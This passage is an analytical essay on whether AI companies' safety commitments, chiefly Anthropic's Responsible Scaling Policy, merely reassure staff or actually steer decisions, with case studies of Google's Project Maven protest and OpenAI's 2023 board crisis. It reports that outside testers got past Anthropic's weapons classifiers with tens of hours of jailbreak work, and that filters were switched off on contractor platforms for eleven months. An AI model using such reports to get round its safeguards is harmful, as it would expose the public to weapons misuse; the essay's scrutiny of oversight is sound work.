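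The release may have been a good idea anyway. *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends it by arguing that OpenAI gets less investment when it has to share it with several comparable companies than it would as a monopolist. That is a reason to want a strong rival to OpenAI, but it doesn't help anyone who took a job at Anthropic because they thought it would stay behind.

Some people apparently joined Anthropic partly because of its safety assurances. According to Mowshowitz, critics asked Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, whether the company had used the RSP to recruit people who were concerned about safety. Thomas answered that the published policy had played some role, but that unwritten assurances about not pushing the frontier had been a "significantly bigger deal". This is one employee's impression, but he had no reason to exaggerate it, since it reflects badly on his employer and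 he accepts some of the blame himself.

The remark about staying behind the frontier also required much less of Anthropic than the RSP did, because it had no effect until the company had a model good enough to lead. The RSP required Anthropic to test its models and protect them from theft, and Mowshowitz, despite his criticism, credits the company with putting in place the stronger safeguards the policy required for more dangerous models.

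### Samin's questions for Anthropic's staff

Samin wrote his essay mainly for people who work at Anthropic or might join. He argues that the company has a strong internal culture, with values that come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He says Anthropic's leaders are under pressure to appear to share those values because they want to keep their staff's talent and loyalty. He thinks it is very unclear what the leaders would do when it matters most.

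Samin asks employees to imagine two companies. The leaders of one care more about winning the race and beating China than about catastrophe, and they have to mislead their employees, who do care about catastrophe. The leaders of the other are truthful. He then asks how likely each company would have been to behave as Anthropic has. This applies Bayes' rule to years of conduct, whereas the example of the invented engineer applied it to a single delayed release. Samin also asks employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. That is good advice whoever is right about Anthropic, because it is easy to excuse a series of small retreats one at a time.

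Several of Samin's examples are edits to the RSP. The October 2023 version committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to defining the tests for the next level of danger before training a model at the current one. Later versions contained neither commitment, and he says Anthropic announced neither change at the time. The company eventually acknowledged, in the policy's list of changes, that it had dropped the commitment about tests, but it attributed the change to the wrong version.

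Another example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made large developers write and follow safety plans. The governor vetoed it in 2024. By Samin's count, Anthropic got most of the amendments it had asked for, but it never formally supported the bill and sent the governor only a mildly favourable letter. Samin says this gave it "acoustic separation", meaning it could tell Amazon, a major investor, that it had not supported the bill while telling its own staff that it had. He is describing what the company could have said, and he doesn't quote anyone at Anthropic saying both things. The employee on the alignment team rejects much of Samin's account and says Anthropic was trying to weaken a strong bill that had no chance of becoming law so that it would have one.

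Samin's most serious claim is that people familiar with the leadership's thinking told him that the letter of the RSP is irrelevant to how leaders actually make decisions, so violations wouldn't matter. This is also his hardest claim to check, because he doesn't name these people. He says that he is protecting his sources and that he saw supporting documents in some cases, but he doesn't say whether this was one of them. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that the leaders ignore danger, because they could be taking precautions they think are wise without consulting the policy. But it would mean that employees who rely on the wording of the RSP are relying on something that doesn't affect leaders' decisions.

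The replies to Samin mostly concern how he put the evidence together. One reader advised using the essay as a collection of links and ignoring most of its narrative. He complained that "untrustworthy" means little unless Samin says whether he is comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or some ideal. He also thought Samin gave too little weight to the possibility that leaders sometimes just change their minds. The reader disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. Samin has since deleted a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee, about staying near the front of the pack, because he learned that it was someone else's memory of a conversation.

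In the essay, Samin answers the point about changing minds by arguing that Anthropic's changes have all made it less cautious. If its leaders were simply learning, some of their revisions should have made the company more cautious. This is a good argument as long as the list of changes is complete. But a search for retreats will miss changes in the other direction, and Samin leaves out most of what the company did to comply with its policy.

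The employee on the alignment team agrees with some of Samin's facts but strongly disagrees with his framing. He says some of the people Samin relies on have lied about Anthropic before, and that he has a lot of non-public information that points to very different conclusions. He had already written a list of things that would make him quit, as Samin recommends, and it includes a severe or wilful violation of the RSP. After the 2026 rewrite of the RSP dropped the pledge to pause, another forum member asked him what would count as a violation if that didn't.

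Outsiders can't check an appeal to information they aren't allowed to see. Employees have a problem with it too, because leaders who wanted to placate them would also give them convincing private explanations. Staff have described meetings and internal chat channels where people asked Amodei hard questions and got answers that felt compelling. Moskovitz also talked to Amodei in private, and came away believing in a commitment that Anthropic's employees now say never existed. An employee who has been in such a meeting should trust the parts of the answer she can verify more than the feeling of reassurance.

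How much an employee can verify depends on the promise. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the 2026 policy from January 2025, and could see drafts close to the final version for at least three months before publication. That access is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company kept staff uninformed, but it fits the idea that they are an important audience. Drafts don't help employees verify a promise made in conversation, though, and people don't read everything they have access to.

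One commenter believes that many Anthropic employees take its leaders at their word too readily, though he thinks the company was probably right to advance the frontier and its leaders have sometimes been right to resist their staff. In his view, most employees are busy with their jobs, and it would take them a lot of time to learn enough about, say, a state bill to tell whether the company was behaving badly. So the premise that employees can't easily check what they are told is only partly right. Many could check much more than they do, but it would take weeks of work and they might not like what they found.

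### Whether anyone is deceived

Samin doesn't seem to insist that leaders deliberately deceive their employees, though talk of placating employees suggests it and the two imaginary companies in his essay encourage that reading. His critics attacked the idea. One called it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were running a coordinated deception, partly because the company is full of people who had quit OpenAI in protest at that kind of behaviour. He thought it much likelier that the leaders mean well but hold biased beliefs, report things selectively in ways that don't feel like deception to them, and sometimes just make mistakes. Samin replied that this was closer to his own view than a summary in which leaders used persuasion and inside information to mislead their staff.

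Employees may instead reassure one another. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company the way Ulysses' crew tied him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic said the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Thomas thinks people take this exchange out of context, and Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Either way, senior staff were defending the policy to outsiders with great conviction. Mowshowitz argues that if they were under a false impression, the company benefited enormously from it and nobody should assume that it was an accident.

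Habryka doesn't think these people were victims. He would be surprised if they said they had been deceived, because they drafted the RSP themselves and were almost certainly involved in changing it. That seems right about the drafters, but it is less convincing about a junior engineer who joined a year later because people she admired told her that the company had bound itself to its commitments. She could end up with a false belief even if everyone she spoke to was sincere.

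Habryka argues that the promises gave employees a social licence, meaning enough acceptance from friends and critics to work at Anthropic without constantly having to defend it. People stopped pressing them, he says, and the senior employees are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Ruben Bloom, another member of this circle, says that in 2022 employees justified their part in the race to him by saying Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. When that no longer held, the RSP became the justification. Mowshowitz says many people who feared AI saw such policies as a compromise, in which a company could carry on for now because it would have to stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

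A safety promise can give employees a social licence to stay even if they don't believe it. Thomas recalls that while he worked at Anthropic, he was fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause was relatively unlikely. Someone with that view isn't staying because he expects the company to pause, but the promise may still make his job easier to explain to a friend who thinks he shouldn't have it. This avoids the weakest part of the five-step argument, because it no longer matters how well employees can check the promise, as long as their friends can't or don't check it.

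If this account is right, a broken promise should anger people outside the company more than people inside it, and employees should soon find another reason to stay. Bloom's story fits that, but it also fits employees who honestly changed their minds about what would help. Nearly all the testimony comes from critics in one small social circle, where people who build AI and people who want to stop it know each other. An engineer whose friends have never worried about AI doesn't need to justify the job to them. The effect is therefore probably small for most of Anthropic's workforce, but it could be large for the safety researchers, who are the hardest to replace.

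### Safety teams as ceremony

The critic who complained to 80,000 Hours extends the same suspicion to the safety teams. He says that many safety researchers at these companies sincerely want to help but play something close to a ceremonial role, because they cannot keep up with the colleagues scaling up the models. He argues that engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first narrowing down what it is for, where it will run and who will use it. AI companies want a product that anyone can use for anything, so their safety staff are left to patch it afterwards. The companies can also point to those staff when they recruit idealistic engineers or argue against stricter rules. He would rather they hired no safety staff and openly admitted that they were scaling recklessly.

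Another forum member replied that it isn't at all obvious that the research is ceremonial, and that even a ceremonial job can be worth taking:

- Safety researchers can see what is going on at a leading company, and can use that knowledge later in their careers.
- Engineers who have lunch every day with someone who is worried will probably take the worry more seriously than if they only talk to each other.
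- Employees can blow the whistle on reckless behaviour, or at least leave a paper trail of internal objections that may matter after an accident.
- If the company's internal politics change, people who have already thought about the problem will be in place.

The critic said he would have some hope that safety staff do more good than harm if some of them blew the whistle on bad practice, but he asked when they would start if they weren't doing so already. He also thought that competition had so far pushed internal politics in the wrong direction. The case for staying to bear witness also depends on employees being free to speak, but until 2024 Anthropic asked some departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements that they were not allowed to mention.

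People who defend working at these companies also argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the main result will be that people who don't worry do the work, and progress will slow only a little. This is a reasonable point about hiring, and it applies to engineers as much as to safety researchers. But it supports staying only if the worried employee does something her replacement would not, such as insisting on a test, refusing to sign off on a release or telling a regulator what she saw. If a safety promise makes her comfortable enough to stop doing those things, the argument no longer supports her staying.

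## The case that safety promises steer the company from within

Worried employees have a better reason to stay if a safety promise also helps them get things done. Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest argument that it does. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), started advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted one, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He then led the rewrite of Anthropic's RSP as version 3.0 and published his own account of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the day it came out (Karnofsky, 2026).

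Karnofsky sees a published standard as a forcing function, a rule or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. If a company says in public that a certain kind of model isn't safe without certain safeguards, it will try hard to have them ready, because "it would be embarrassing to fall short". He thinks this works even if the company can amend the standard. If he is right, critics who read these policies for loopholes miss most of what the policies do.

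### What the policies were for

Karnofsky gives three goals that he had for such policies in 2023:

1. To make companies work urgently on safeguards.
2. To try out practices that governments could later require. If politicians took AI risk seriously, they could treat what companies already did as a minimum. If they didn't, voluntary practices might be the best anyone could get.
3. To build agreement about what the risks are and what might reduce them, partly by getting companies to connect their tests to specific threats.

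He says a voluntary pause in AI development was "never a major part of the hope". He didn't want careful companies to slow down alone while careless ones went ahead. METR's original description of the idea suggested an exception for that case. A company could carry on if its rivals' work was too dangerous and it had tried everything else, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

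By this standard, a company that never pauses hasn't necessarily failed. But Karnofsky is describing his own goals, and Anthropic adopted its first policy before he worked there. He also accepts that the company is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to stop. Someone who took a job because of that impression won't be much reassured to learn that one of the designers had a different goal.

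The second goal has partly succeeded. The companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI. But Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require something that companies already do.

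### How a requirement reached the product

His main example of a forcing function is Anthropic's work to stop people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make these weapons, it needed ASL-3 protections, including strong resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

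Anthropic published an outline of the planned safeguards in October 2024 and switched them on in May 2025. Karnofsky describes the work in between, and since then, as a long chain of jobs for different parts of the company:

- Researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. He says they gave this priority largely because the RSP created pressure to.
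- Engineers built the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, tried to keep them fast and cheap, and had to adapt those systems whenever the classifiers changed.
- Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked by mistake, and decided which customers could have an exemption.
- Others worked with outside companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms, to make sure that they ran the same protections.

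Many of these people were busy, answered to different managers and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The RSP made clear to all of them that the company's leaders had publicly declared this goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, took part in decisions that might affect it and met regularly with people from many departments. Karnofsky advised teams that weren't sure what the policy required of them.

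He thinks that without something very much like the RSP, only some teams would have prioritized the work, and the protections would have been weak because so many things have to go right at once. Companies often get many departments to cooperate on something that makes money, but this product feature costs money and annoys customers. His strong impression is that the departments cooperated because of the RSP.

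The company also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. According to Karnofsky, collecting the information showed staff where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update of the report. This is the most convincing detail in his account, because people's reluctance to write an embarrassing explanation can influence decisions without anyone having to threaten to resign or even be very brave.

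Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Oliver Habryka, replying to him, doubted it was much of a success, because he thought anyone could get a dangerous answer out of a model with about ten hours' work. Others pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections didn't cover at the time. One of the people behind that example agreed, but said they had later got past the biological protections too, with roughly 40 hours of work. They said the flaw was fixed after they reported it. The protections seem to make misuse harder for a determined and capable group, but not to reliably prevent it.

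### Where the pressure did less good

ASL-3 also included a security standard, meant mainly to prevent the theft of model weights. Karnofsky calls its effect mixed. Anthropic built up its security staff faster, which he thinks was good. It also put a lot of work into a few prominent measures, such as limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. He worries that these drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

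People at Anthropic also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he believes the company would probably have met that version without some of the new measures. Anthropic settled this on May 14, 2025, by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, the same month it declared the protections active. This somewhat weakens the theory that embarrassment makes a company do the work, since rewriting a footnote is a much easier way to avoid falling short.

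Preparing for the next level, ASL-4, went worse. Staff generally understood that it would require protecting the weights from government hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready unless the company stopped developing models, perhaps for years, or restricted them so much that the effect was similar. The urgency that staff had felt about ASL-3 disappeared. Teams could try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline didn't arrive.

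Habryka says he warned for years that this goal was unachievable, and that almost every Anthropic employee he talked to dismissed the warning. If he remembers these conversations correctly, staff found an unachievable goal reassuring for a long time before it became a burden.

The unreachable goal also affected how the company measured risk. If staff had declared that a model crossed the threshold, the RSP would have required a pause or slowdown that would have been extremely expensive for Anthropic and, in Karnofsky's opinion, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the threshold or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. But he admits that the people judging whether its models were dangerous had a strong reason to say no, which is roughly what critics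 had suspected.

### The argument against rigid promises

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic set its ASL-4 targets by asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them.

He wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", and thinks that rigid promises often fail to achieve this. They can bind a company to the wrong action, because nobody in 2023 could predict which safeguards would matter most in 2026. People who must carry out a requirement they think is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. If safety rules repeatedly burden the business and achieve little, people inside and outside the company may turn against safety work in general.

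A small example is Anthropic's first policy, which required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late. It said the delay had made the tests better, and it changed the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Karnofsky could reasonably cite this as a rigid rule that got in the way of good work, but a critic could equally say that the company missed a deadline and then loosened the rule.

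Some people want rigid promises because they don't trust the companies. Karnofsky replies that a company that adopted a policy only to look good will abandon it when it becomes expensive, however strict the wording, and that strict wording distorts planning at a company that cares about safety. His argument leaves out companies whose leaders care somewhat about safety and disagree among themselves. At such a company, a firm rule could help the more cautious leaders win an argument they would otherwise lose.

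His argument from distorted risk assessment is stronger, but it supports more than one remedy. The pressure arose because Anthropic assessed its own models and would have faced consequences for an unwelcome result. Version 3.0 removes most of those consequences. Anthropic could instead have had someone else assess the models.

Williams and Freund mostly agree with Karnofsky, though they were fairly hostile to the new policy at first. They think Anthropic was already unlikely to pause, and that if it had kept the old promise and relied on the exception for reckless rivals, it would have had an incentive to understate how much danger its own models added. They prefer that the company be honest about what it will do. But they say Anthropic could have made more firm promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very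 capable models. Karnofsky's objections to rigidity apply much less to promises like these, because a company can know in advance that it can keep them.

### What version 3.0 put in place of hard limits

The old RSP combined recommendations for the whole industry, a way of assessing risk and a plan for Anthropic itself. Karnofsky separated these. The industry recommendations no longer bind Anthropic, and the pledge to pause is gone, but the company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

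The plan is now a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) says the company hopes that publishing the goals will put pressure on departments that need to work together. The goals aren't binding, and staff argued about whether they would work as well as the old commitments. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic. He thinks the old policy got most of its force from everyone knowing that leaders had publicly backed a goal, and that a team that misses a goal can still expect embarrassment, annoyed bosses and bad performance reviews. He also thinks people work harder towards a target they might reach, just as a runner tries harder for a personal best than for a world record.

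Risk Reports replace the old assessments. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Each report will explain why the company decided to continue. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest, because staff no longer trigger a pause by admitting that a model is dangerous. Nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good, but he hopes outsiders will compare them with other companies' reports and the companies with the worst ones will feel pressure to improve.

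Outside reviewers could supply some of that pressure, but the policy requires a review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a lot from the public version of the report. Karnofsky says that an unfair verdict could do great damage, since the company couldn't discuss secret details in public to defend itself. It is also hard to find a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic, whose employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviews. He would have preferred a lower threshold, and says that the company is aiming for regular reviews before the policy requires them. Williams and Freund reply that if too few suitable organisations exist, Anthropic could help create them, and that until then it is judging its own work.

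### What has happened to the goals and reports

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals the company has finished or changed, so readers can check some of them.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data, so as to detect misuse | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29. Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
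| Start experimental projects on extreme security | April 1, 2026 | Started two |
| Plan a prototype of a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 in favour of other security work, then "broadly achieved" |
| Check systematically that Claude's training matches its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly done. Retired October 19 |
| Find weaknesses in the weapons classifiers better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

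This is a better record than a purely ceremonial plan would produce. The last goal was a research problem, and in February the company was only moderately confident of solving it. Anthropic reports that its automated system matched or beat the best outside tester in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic set and graded that test itself, but it published the test eight months beforehand.

The retired goal is less impressive. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about Claude's behaviour thoroughly, and admits it tested them less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. That may be sensible, and Karnofsky would say a company should be able to drop work that turns out to be useless. But a team that had run out of time could give the same explanation. When the company decided not to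 set a follow-up goal on customer data, it said other internal processes would create enough pressure to act, but outsiders cannot see those processes.

METR, which had reviewed a trial version of a risk report in 2025, criticized one section of the first full report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared later. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that proved little, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the section. METR took those changes into account in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still thought that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

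The second Risk Report appeared on August 14, 2026, within the promised six months. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but was not slowing development broadly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), senior people argued on both sides, and Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The company chose the worse rating anyway, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, though it gave up very little by doing so.

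That article's headline refers to a much more damaging disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that are Karnofsky's main success story did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the most worrying ones that weren't part of deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company now thinks undiscovered problems of this kind are more likely. The February report hadn't considered these platforms, and Anthropic has since corrected one of its ratings for that month from "very low" to "low".

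The gap was open when Karnofsky published his essay. His list of people who had to cooperate includes engineers, customers and partner companies, but not whoever ran the contractor platforms. As far as anyone knows, nobody decided to break the promise. The forcing function worked on the teams that knew they had to help keep the promise. To its credit, Anthropic itself described the failure in a report it publishes because of the RSP.

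Changes to the policy since February have gone in both directions. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request an outside review of Risk Reports. This counts against Samin's claim that the revisions always make the policy less cautious. But the Trust didn't use the power in August, and Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should at least do so next time. In May the company also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web reports that a model used to reach the threshold if it significantly helped dangerous groups, and now reaches it only if it can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may already meet the old threshold but don't meet the new one. There may be good technical reasons for the change. Still, Karnofsky expected softer consequences to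 take the pressure off decisions about thresholds, and three months later the company changed one that its models might otherwise have crossed.

### How much of this to believe

Most of the evidence about what the RSP did inside Anthropic comes from Karnofsky, who works there and has spent years on these policies. He admits enough failures to be credible, but they are all failures of the old policy, which he was arguing to replace. Williams and Freund judge the design from outside the company and can't confirm what happened in its meetings.

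It is also hard to know what would have happened without a policy. All the leading companies have one, so there is no similar company to compare against. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, since a terrorist attack planned with Claude would be a disaster for the business. The closest comparison is within Anthropic, where the same policy produced a burst of work on ASL-3 and very little on ASL-4. That fits Karnofsky's view that achievable goals work better, but it would also fit a company that does the safety work it can afford and drops the rest.

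My best guess is that the policy made the protections arrive earlier and cover more of the company than they otherwise would have. But that effect depends on somebody being embarrassed, and for Karnofsky that is the people who take such policies seriously. He says the policies get most of their effect from them, and he expects good practice to start at companies that have "truly bought-in employees".

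Suppose a large customer complains about the classifiers and asks for an exemption. If someone involved in the decision cares about the public goal, she says that the company would have to explain the exemption in its next report, and her colleagues have to answer her. If nobody cares, the customer gets the exemption and the report describes it vaguely. Leaders who care can partly make up for indifferent staff through performance reviews and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Journalists and regulators can also embarrass the company, but only over what they can see, and for eleven months they could not see that the contractor platforms had no filters.

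A safety promise steers a company through the same employees whom critics think it is meant to placate, and it can do both at once. A researcher may stay at Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy and then use the policy to win arguments she would otherwise have lost. If the policy reassures her so much that she stops checking whether the company follows it, it loses much of its force, and outsiders may see little difference in the company's next report.

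## The case that employee pressure gives promises their force

If a safety promise works only when someone inside the company insists on it, the people who insist may matter more than the wording. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, argued in the autumn of 2026 that staff should object loudly when their company does something wrong, and sometimes quit and say why in public. He thinks this pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because companies are scared their staff will "conclude that they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

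Wiblin doesn't think staff can do it alone. He also wants journalists to uncover what companies are doing, experts to explain what is wrong with it, and advocates to make sure the public notices. He says events are moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for a law.

Critics who say that companies placate their staff start from the same premise, that the companies need people who worry about AI. Wiblin concludes that those people can demand something in return for staying. But as he describes it, the company fears what its staff will think, and it can address that either by behaving better or by persuading them that it already behaves well. Persuasion is often easier. So evidence that a company responded to its employees also needs to show whether they got a change in conduct or another promise, and whether the company would have done the same thing without them.

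Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that, almost without fail, other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this.

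He gives no numbers or examples, and the story makes his company look good. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about. A rival can also be "interested" in a practice without adopting it. If it loses candidates to a company with a published safety policy, it can publish one too.

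### When leaving or objecting works

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Managers take complaints more seriously from people who might leave. But people who can leave easily may not bother to complain, and those who care most about quality tend to go first, so the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can help by keeping people around long enough to object.

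A threat to leave an AI company is credible if the employee has skills that are hard to replace and somewhere else to go. The other employer also has to be better on the issue in dispute. A researcher who objects to military work, for example, can't credibly threaten to join a rival that also does it. Objecting from inside depends more on numbers, because a company can easily ignore or fire one critic but not half of its engineers. Publicity helps in both cases, since customers, legislators and future recruits then hear the complaint too.

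Hirschman also saw how voice could become a ritual. He wrote about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had listened. An AI company could treat its safety researchers in much the same way without anyone intending it.

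His argument about organisations that harm the public fits AI even better. A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but a member who resigns from a dangerous organisation still has to live with what it does. Members may therefore stay to prevent the worst, and staying seems more important as things get worse. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, describing former colleagues in a similar position. He says many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

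### Google and Project Maven

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons is the clearest case of a promise written under staff pressure. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning, some of it supplied by Google, to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, saw that this might look bad and urged colleagues, in an email that later leaked, to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the deal.

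Most staff learned of the contract in early 2018. In April, more than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. The number of signatories later reached about 4,000. That was fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, but they included people whom Google's AI business needed. About a dozen people resigned, and newspapers covered the dispute for weeks.

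On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. According to press accounts, she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company, so there is little reason to doubt that the protest caused the decision. The staff had changed what Google did, although the company first served out the contract.

A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. They listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

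This was narrower than what the signatories had asked for. It isn't clear that the weapons clause would have ruled out Maven itself, because labeling objects in drone footage doesn't injure anyone, though an officer may use the labels to choose a target. Google had defended the project as non-offensive during the staff protests.

The principles did have some effect. In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud-computing contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications. Amazon was the favourite to win, so Google gave up a small chance of winning the contract.

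They didn't stop Google selling general computing services to governments and armed forces. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The Pentagon also continued Maven with other contractors, such as Palantir. So the protest changed what Google did but probably had much less effect on how armies use AI.

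On February 4, 2025, Google removed its whole list of applications it would not pursue. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and senior executive James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The revised principles still mention international law and human rights but don't rule out weapons.

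Google could drop the promise partly because no outsider had the power to enforce it. The employees who had won it were also in a weaker position by then. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it fired around 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. Leaving had also become a weaker threat, because an engineer who wouldn't work on military AI had few leading companies left to choose from. During 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses of its models, and Meta and Anthropic made their models available to American defence agencies.

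The promise may have weakened the protest that produced it. In 2018 the campaigners had one contract to oppose, with an expiry date. Once Google had published its principles, an objector had to show that a particular deal broke them, often without seeing the contract. Some of the organisers left over the next few years. Nobody can know whether a permanent campaign would have saved the clause, but by 2025 executives could remove it without expecting another protest like the one in 2018.

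Staff have continued to object on a smaller scale. About 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. After Google removed the clause, around 300 of DeepMind's London staff reportedly tried to join a union, partly because of military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon nevertheless gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December the Pentagon made a version of Google's Gemini model available across the department. If about 4,000 signatures could end a contract in 2018 and a few hundred achieved little later, the number of people objecting probably matters, but Google also wanted military customers much more by then.

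### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023 by bringing back the chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit board controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. That mission was that advanced AI should benefit humanity. On November 17 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

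Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter to the board, threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted to remove Altman a few days earlier. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

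The OpenAI employees' threat to leave was unusually credible because nearly all of them had signed it, their skills were scarce, the dispute had worldwide attention, and a rich company had offered to hire them all. Investors were also pressing the board, but OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, and the directors had no obvious way to test whether the employees were bluffing.

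The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. Some people may have signed mainly to protect the sale, but others were loyal to Altman, feared that the company would collapse, or were angry that the board had explained so little. It would also have been hard to refuse a colleague who asked for a signature that weekend. Nobody can tell from the letter how many people had each motive.

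It isn't clear that the board dismissed Altman because of safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI reported in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the reason, the staff defeated the only body with the formal power to put the mission ahead of profit. Any later board will know that it can't easily dismiss a chief executive whom the staff support.

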